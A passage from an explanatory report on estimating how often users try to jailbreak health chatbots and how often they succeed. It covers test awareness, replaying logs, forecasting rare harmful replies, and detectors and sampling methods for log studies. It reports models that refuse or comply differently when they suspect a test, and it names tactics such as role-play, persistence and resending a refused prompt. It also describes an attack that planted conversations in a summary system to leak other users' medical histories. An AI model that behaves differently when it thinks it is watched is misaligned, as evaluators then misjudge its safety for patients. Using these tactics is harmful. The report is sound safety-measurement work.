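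The two columns also measure different things. A model may be able to identify a test when asked, even if it would not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In 8 of the 15 scheming datasets, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned being tested, although the detector classified essentially all of them as tests.

A model's awareness of being tested matters for a jailbreak test only if it changes the model's answers, which it could do in either direction. The model might refuse more because it infers that the tester wants a refusal, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is, or it might comply more because no real patient can come to harm. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found signs of both in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. The reasoning of three open models showed awareness of a test on 7% to 23% of prompts from HarmBench, a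 public set of harmful requests. Abdelnabi and Salem then altered the models internally to raise or lower that awareness. Raising it made the models carry out more harmful requests on tasks with obviously fictional details. The effect varied on realistic tasks, where lowering awareness doubled harmful compliance for one model, Qwen3. Compliance on HarmBench didn't change significantly.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent study posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar split. Two models received the same notice that safety researchers would review the reply, and one refused harmful requests much less often while the other refused much more often. If awareness of being tested changes two chatbots' behaviour in opposite ways, a test can rank them wrongly even when both detect it equally often. This awareness can also distort a trend, because a newer model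 that is better at detecting tests may score better without being any safer for patients.

Testers can't fix this by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal activity linked to such remarks in one open model, and its refusals fell. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. Refusals fell even in replies where the model hadn't mentioned a test to begin with.

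*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. Newer models don't always produce such statements more often. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.

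The 5% figure for real use may be too low a baseline for jailbreaks. Williams and colleagues noticed that many of the real conversations the detector mistook for tests came from people informally trying out what the model could do, and some real jailbreak attempts look just like that. A model may therefore suspect a test when a hobbyist pastes in a role-play prompt, so the gap in test awareness between synthetic and real attempts could be smaller than the table suggests. The gap could still be as large as the table suggests when a patient simply keeps asking for a dose.

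### Replay without private logs

An operator that hasn't launched its health chatbot has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, although these were two to three years old and came from volunteers. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying the WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

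*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models, which gives a better idea of how far forecasts miss. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An operator with a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies should be prepared for anything from about 1 to 110. That range is too wide to support a promise to a regulator, but such forecasts can separate common problems from rare ones.

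An operator could replay the health conversations in HealthChat-11K, some of which come from WildChat, through its complete product to see how it handles leading questions and misplaced assumptions in people's own words. If it found no failures in 11,000 conversations, the true failure rate on similar conversations could still be as high as about 0.03%. The operator could not check the forecast against a real rate until after launch, and nobody has validated this kind of forecast for medical advice.

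WildChat's short conversations also contain little persistence, and 3% of Sheahan and Carroll's sample consisted of nothing but a greeting.

Their most encouraging result for synthetic testing is that a wholly synthetic test seems able to rank models much as replayed conversations do. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic multi-turn conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models.

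This does not validate jailbreak tests, however. Both scores measure general conduct, and Sheahan and Carroll suspect that Petri's may partly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. Newer models also generally scored better, so any two reasonable tests might agree on much of the order. Sheahan and Carroll also could not compare the ranking with the other companies' real failure rates, which are private.

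### Where replay falls short for jailbreak attempts

Replay produces one reply and stops, so the user never reacts to the new model. Although this matters little for a failure such as an invented fact, it is a serious limitation when forecasting how persistent users will be, because how often they ask again depends on how often the chatbot refuses.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a dose that a chatbot should withhold. The old model gives it to 600 of them and refuses 400, and half of those refused (200) ask once more. The new model gives the dose in response to 10% of first requests and 30% of second ones. Replaying the old conversations would therefore produce 160 failures, 100 on first requests and 60 on second ones. In real use, the new model would refuse 900 people, and if half of them asked again, it would fail another 135 times, for a total of 235. Replay misses about a third of these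 failures because the old model refused fewer people, so its conversations contain fewer second requests.

The recorded messages may also make little sense after the new model's reply. When a replay starts from a later message, the conversation still contains the old model's answers, including any partial disclosure or refusal that the new model would have worded differently. Fixed scripts have a similar weakness, although the messages in a replay were at least written by a real user responding to a model's actual replies.

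Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. This may hold for average rates across all ChatGPT use, where few people push back, but not for jailbreaks. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), pushback from simulated adolescents made chatbots break their limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often.

Rare failures are also hard to measure by replay. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. If one message in 1,000 is an attempt to get a particular kind of dangerous advice, and 1% of those attempts succeed, the failure occurs once in 100,000 messages. A replay of 100,000 random messages then has a 37% chance of containing no such failure. Developers can sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards, but many health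 operators won't have enough conversations of any kind. OpenAI presents replay as a complement to red-teaming.

Old conversations also can't contain tactics that users invent later, so the forecast will miss any new jailbreak prompt that spreads online after a release. The check on GPT-5.4 covered only days 7 to 21 after release, which gave people little time to learn the new model's weaknesses. Failure rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that.

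### Extrapolating rare failures from small tests

A test of a few hundred requests can produce no harmful replies even when there is a real risk of them once millions of people use the product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate that risk. For each request, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's reply will contain the harmful content, rather than recording whether the request succeeded once. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 therefore counts as a small risk instead of zero.

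Such small risks add up over many users, just as they do when one person keeps asking. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. In practice, a few unusually effective requests often carry most of the risk, so the method tries to forecast how effective the best request in a much larger set will be. It first converts each probability into a score:

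ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the highest scores, the share *S* of requests that score above ψ tends to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small test. They then extend it to the point where *S* is 1/*n*, which gives the highest score to expect from *n* requests.

They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how often the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they counted useful instructions in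 any wording, and their predictions of whether the most effective request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describes a way to estimate the individual probabilities with less computation. The method creates unsafe versions of the model, which give harmful replies often enough to count, and uses them to estimate the original model's rate.

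Both methods could help a health operator that already has a realistic set of requests, but neither can supply one. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. A language model wrote their requests for dangerous substances, and they checked the forecasts against more requests from the same source, not against real users. They also didn't test forecasts for deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test. Most importantly for jailbreaks, they assume that attackers don't adapt, but a patient who rewords her question after every refusal is no longer sending requests from the distribution the operator measured.

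## How to study jailbreak attempts in a health chatbot's logs

An operator needs realistic requests to forecast rare failures, and it can take them from its health chatbot's logs once the chatbot is in use. It can also check the forecast against the real failure rate in those logs. There is no published count of jailbreak attempts to use as a model, so the procedure below combines methods from research on related questions.

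1. Get users' consent and an independent ethics review.
2. Remove identifying details, and replace account names with codes so that each user's conversations stay linked.
3. Write down what counts as an attempt before reading any conversations.
4. Draw a random sample from a fixed period, and record which model version, system prompt and safeguards were in use.
5. Run an automated detector over the sample.
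6. Have clinicians and security specialists read the flagged conversations, mixed with some unflagged ones.
7. Code the tactic, length and outcome of each attempt.
8. Report rates per message, per conversation and per user, with margins of error.

### Consent and privacy

Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is weak evidence that a user has agreed to a study like this. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that people confide symptoms to chatbots that aren't bound by professional secrecy, under terms that most users never read. Researchers should ask for consent separately and tell users that people may read their conversations. The ethics board should also decide in advance what reviewers do if a conversation suggests that someone is in danger. The conversation may be months old, and contacting the user would break the anonymity the study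 promised.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the use of health data only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. It doesn't apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) released its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation in July. Under the draft, data are anonymous if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). An operator that can still match its codes to accounts therefore holds personal data, even if a researcher who receives only summary tables does not.

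The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It would normally apply to a hospital's chatbot, but Terms.Law's *Washington Mental Health AI Chatbot Privacy* says it almost never applies to a mental health chatbot offered directly to consumers. State law may apply instead. Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, sending chat content to another company's model counts as sharing health data unless the operator has the right consent and contracts. An operator that wants to use an outside LLM judge has to arrange these before the study begins.

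A rare disease, a village and a date of surgery can together identify a patient even after names are removed. Linking a user's conversations adds to the risk, but researchers need those links to study persistence. Deng, Zhao and colleagues used the search tool for public chat logs presented in *WILDVIS* (2024) to find a WildChat user who had revealed personal information, then followed the code for that user's internet address to further conversations. The user appeared to work for an immigration firm and had disclosed clients' details.

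Stored logs can also be exposed. *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (Madrid-García and Rujas, 2026) examined a public chatbot that answered patients' medical questions. Anyone could retrieve its 1,000 most recent conversations without logging in, although it was described publicly as not storing chat histories. The records contained no direct identifiers, but they included the full text of patients' questions over several months. The developers took the chatbot offline after the researchers alerted them in April 2026. The chatbot had mostly deflected direct requests for its hidden instructions, so a test of its replies alone would have missed the problem. Researchers should work on a copy of the logs that the public website cannot reach, limit who can open it, and delete it on a set date.

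### Defining and coding an attempt

Reviewers need a written list of what the chatbot should withhold so that they can recognise attempts consistently. Trying to get anything on the list counts as an attempt, even in polite language that a toxicity rule would miss. Reviewers can then code each attempt as follows.

| Field | What reviewers record |
|---|---|
| Request | Dose, diagnosis, self-harm method, other |
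| Tactic | None, repetition, claimed authority, role-play, emotional appeal, disguised text, other |
| Apparent purpose | Care for oneself or a relative, distress, curiosity, testing, unclear |
| Length | Turn of the first request, number of requests, turn of the first prohibited answer |
| Outcome | Refusal, partial answer or full answer, and whether the chatbot offered help |

The study should separately count conversations in which someone says they want to die but asks for nothing prohibited, because that person is in distress and isn't attempting a jailbreak. If a person in distress asks for a method, the conversation belongs in both counts. Curiosity is harder to identify, because a question about how an overdose damages the liver could come from a student or from someone planning an overdose. Reviewers need the "unclear" code for such cases, since RICoTA's annotators agreed only moderately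 about users' purposes.

Staff tests look just like genuine jailbreak attempts, so the operator should exclude known staff and contractor accounts before sampling. If 200 staff tests stayed in a sample with 500 genuine attempts, the apparent rate of attempts would be 40% too high.

Clinicians are better able to judge whether an answer was dangerous for a particular patient, and security specialists are better able to recognise a jailbreak tactic. At least two reviewers should code each conversation without knowing whether the detector flagged it, and a third should settle disagreements. Reviewers who agree that a problem occurred may still disagree about when it began. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), clinical annotators placed the start of a risk at the same turn in only 61.3% of the conversations where at least two of them had found one. A study that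 reports the turn of the first prohibited answer should also report how closely reviewers agreed on it.

### Linking a user's conversations

If conversations aren't linked by user, someone who is refused on Monday and tries again on Tuesday looks like two people. Accounts are the most reliable way to link them. Hicke and Tomlinson could follow Copilot users through logins and cookies, but for WildChat they had only coded IP addresses, which several people may share. They removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, along with about 677,000 conversations from those addresses.

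A random sample of conversations also breaks up users' histories. To study whole histories, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled users instead, taking about 250 who had been active on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days. This gives enough heavy users to study but greatly over-represents them, so any overall rate must be weighted to correct for this.

### Detectors and risk monitors

An operator with millions of conversations needs software to choose which ones people read. Ash's two-stage classifier is one example.

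Hu and colleagues' detector for multi-turn jailbreaks processes each message separately, then looks for patterns across messages, such as escalation or a return to a refused topic. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, which uses GPT-5 to read a whole mental health conversation and mark eight kinds of risk. The table shows how each performed, with 95% confidence intervals for ASTRA.

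| Tool and target | Share of cases found | False alarms among other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' detector, jailbreaks | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test, jailbreaks | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| ASTRA, user's thoughts of self-harm | 100% (84–100%) | 0% (0–5%) |
| ASTRA, user's misuse of the chatbot | 85% (55–98%) | 2% (0–8%) |
| ASTRA, chatbot's poor response to self-harm | 74% (54–90%) | 0% (0–5%) |

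None of these results comes from a health chatbot's logs. Clinicians wrote ASTRA's 100 test conversations. Its "misuse" category covers using a therapy chatbot for something else, such as entertainment, so it doesn't measure jailbreak attempts. ASTRA detected every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm but missed about a quarter of the chatbot's poor responses to them, which are the most important failures to find in a log study.

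Hu and colleagues tested their detector on a set of conversations in which 41.7% were jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were real jailbreaks. With the same error rates, only about 14% of its flags would be correct in logs where 0.5% of conversations contained a jailbreak. The detector was also trained on conversations labeled as jailbreaks only if the chatbot had produced harmful content, so it may miss attempts that the chatbot refused.

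### Searching and mapping the logs

Visual tools let researchers explore logs for attempts that the designers of automated detectors didn't expect. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar conversations on a map, shows where a moderation tool flagged a message, and compares single prompts with 666 known jailbreaks. One researcher used it to look for users in WildChat who kept trying after a refusal. Filtering for conversations with a short initial refusal and a later reply that the moderation tool flagged reduced more than half a million conversations to 503. In one of them, the user got past the refusal by sending the same prompt again.

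Eight of nine experts agreed that the system made jailbreaks easy to find, but Jin and colleagues did not measure how many it missed. The filter also relied on a tool that detects content such as sexual or violent text, so it would probably overlook a dangerous dose given in polite language.

WildVis can search the public logs in about half a second. Its map positions each conversation by the user's first message, so a conversation that starts with a headache and ends with demands for an opioid would appear near other conversations about headaches. Deng and colleagues intend WildVis for exploration, not final counts.

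### Summaries without reading the conversations

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), now called Anthropic Insights, lets researchers study conversations without reading them. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few users or conversations. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

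Clio can reveal conversations that a safety classifier misses. Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, though Tamkin and colleagues point out that the model may have refused the unflagged requests. They also say that Clio can't establish a user's intent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, and both limits matter when studying jailbreak attempts.

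In 2026, three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations this way. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a team at the University of Oxford found that users tended to push back in the same conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Questions that had worked on WildChat sometimes produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations, and the mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals.

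*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns against using the size of these groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure rates. For jailbreak attempts, a suitable question would be whether the user asked again after a refusal, with "no refusal" as one of the answers.

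Anthropic also withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, although it described most of what they were trying to get. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets outside researchers learn more about the requests than about the tactics. An operator could publish counts for each type of tactic without revealing users' wording.

Researchers disagree about how well such summaries protect users' privacy. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to make its summaries reveal what another user had written. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic medical conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult on the real system, because the added conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. An outside team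 it hired could not identify any users from the published summaries. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider attackers who add conversations, and that users are protected mainly because adding enough of them is impractical.

A study of jailbreak attempts can avoid much of this risk by publishing numbers instead of written summaries. Even then, hiding the count for a category with only one user doesn't help if readers can work it out by subtracting the other counts from the total.

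### From flagged conversations to a rate

Suppose 500 of 100,000 conversations contain a jailbreak attempt, and a detector flags 80% of the attempts (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the other conversations unflagged (its specificity).

| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 995 | 1,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,505 | 98,605 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

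Only 29% of the flagged conversations contain an attempt. Flagged conversations make up 1.4% of all conversations, and an operator that published that figure as the rate of attempts would overstate the true rate almost threefold.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, uses the detector's known error rates to recover the true rate:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

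In this example, the corrected rate is (0.01395 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00395 / 0.79, or 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval, because in practice researchers have to estimate the two error rates from conversations that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation.

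When attempts are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can make the corrected rate of attempts very inaccurate. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 conversations that contain no attempt and find that the detector wrongly flagged 10. The true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Correcting with 0.5% gives an attempt rate of 1.1%, more than twice the true figure, while correcting with 1.8% gives a negative rate.

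A weaker detector makes the correction less stable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate's variance grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator, so a fall from 0.79 to 0.40 would roughly quadruple it. The paper also warns against using one set of error rates to compare two models. If a new chatbot version words its refusals differently, the detector may miss more attempts, and the corrected estimate would then show a change in users' behaviour that never happened. The operator should estimate the error rates separately for each version, using its own logs.

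### Finding what the detector missed

If people can read all 1,395 flagged conversations, they will find the 400 real attempts among them and won't need to estimate the false-alarm rate. They still won't know how many attempts the detector missed, which here is 100. If they also read 1,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, they can expect to find about one of those 100, and there is a 36% chance they will find none. If they find exactly one, their best estimate of the total is 499 attempts, but anything from about 400 to 950 is plausible.

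Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The researchers divide the conversations into groups and read a larger share of the groups most likely to contain attempts. For example, 80 of the 100 missed attempts might be among 5,000 conversations that the detector almost flagged, so the researchers would read more of those. They then weight each attempt they find by the number of conversations it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number read from that group.

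| Group | Conversations | Number read | Weight | Attempts expected among those read | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,395 | 1,395 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Almost flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Others | 93,605 | 500 | 187 | 0.1 | 20 |

The reviewers still read 1,000 unflagged conversations, but the standard error of the estimated number of missed attempts falls from about 99 to 67. Most of the remaining error comes from the last group, where each attempt the reviewers find would add 187 to the estimate.

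Weighting a sample can change estimates a lot, as Hicke and Tomlinson's check of their labels shows. On a stratified sample, two people agreed with the model's labels for whether a task was complete 52% and 39% of the time. Weighting the sample to match the full set of conversations raised those estimates to 72% and 81%.

Weights also correct the estimated mix of tactics. Suppose that 300 of the 400 flagged attempts use role-play and 100 use plain persistence, while all 100 missed attempts use persistence. Persistence then makes up 25% of flagged attempts but 40% of all attempts. If the detector recognised elaborate attacks best, testers who relied only on flagged conversations would keep concentrating on those attacks.

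### When reviewers find no failures

If *n* independent conversations contain no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. With a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 600 conversations, the limit is about 0.5%.

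This limit applies to conversations, not attempts. If 0.5% of conversations contain an attempt, a sample of 600 includes about three. Even if the chatbot refuses all three, the true success rate of attempts could be as high as 63%. (This figure uses the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for such a small number.) To learn how well the safeguards resist attempts, the operator needs a sample of attempts.

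The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent, but a person who gets round a safeguard once may well do it again. If the 600 conversations came from 60 users with ten each, and outcomes for the same user had a correlation of 0.2, the sample would give about as much information as 214 independent conversations, and the upper limit would rise to 1.4%.

### What the logs leave out

A user who gives up after one refusal and a user who then gets the answer from another chatbot leave the same record in the logs. The operator can count both as failed attempts but can't conclude that neither was harmed. A stricter chatbot may have a lower jailbreak success rate partly because its most determined users have left. The operator could use a short survey after a refusal to ask people what they did next, though those who answer may not be typical.

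People who refuse consent are missing from the study. Suppose 70% of users agree and 0.5% of their conversations contain an attempt, compared with 2% for the other 30% of users. If both groups use the chatbot equally often, the overall rate is 0.95%, almost double what the study would find. Weighting by age or country can't fix this if users refused because of what they had asked. The operator should at least report the consent rate and show how the result would change under different assumptions about the missing users.

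Some attempts will also fall outside the written definition. A user might upload a photograph of a prescription and ask the chatbot to "correct" the dose, which a definition based on requests for information could overlook. Reviewers should read some unflagged conversations without a checklist and describe anything that seems wrong. If they find a new kind of attempt, researchers have to revise the definition and recode earlier conversations. Otherwise, the rate of attempts will appear to rise just because reviewers have started counting the new kind.

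### Building better tests from the logs

The coded attempts show the real mix of tactics and requests, which an operator needs to reweight its synthetic test. The test scenarios should also match real attempts in length and in how much the user reveals at first. Testers should write new messages instead of lightly editing real ones, because a patient's story can still be recognisable after rewording.

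To find out whether the new test predicts anything, the operator has to check it against conversations that weren't used to design it. The operator could build the test from January to June conversations, record its predictions, and compare them with what happens from July to September. It could use the old test's prediction and a forecast of no change as baselines. If the model changes in July, the operator should run the test on the new version before its release.

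The later months must contain enough attempts to test the forecast. If 50 of 500 attempts succeed, the true success rate is probably between 7.5% and 13%, which is precise enough to reject a forecast of 20%. If 6 of 60 succeed, the range is about 4% to 21%, so the same forecast can't be rejected.

The overall rate can also look right by accident. In the earlier example of the tactic mix, reweighting predicted a success rate of 25.9% for the first chatbot. Suppose the later months turn out as follows.

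| Tactic | Predicted share of attempts | Actual share | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Role-play | 19% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| Plain persistence | 80% | 60% | 30% | 40% |

The actual overall rate is 27.9%, only two points above the forecast, because two errors partly offset each other. The change in the mix alone would have lowered the rate by 4 points, but the higher success rate for persistence raised it by 6. The error in the success rate matters more for the test's design, because it suggests that real users are better at persisting than the simulated ones. The operator could then compare the two groups' second and third messages to see what the simulated users do differently.
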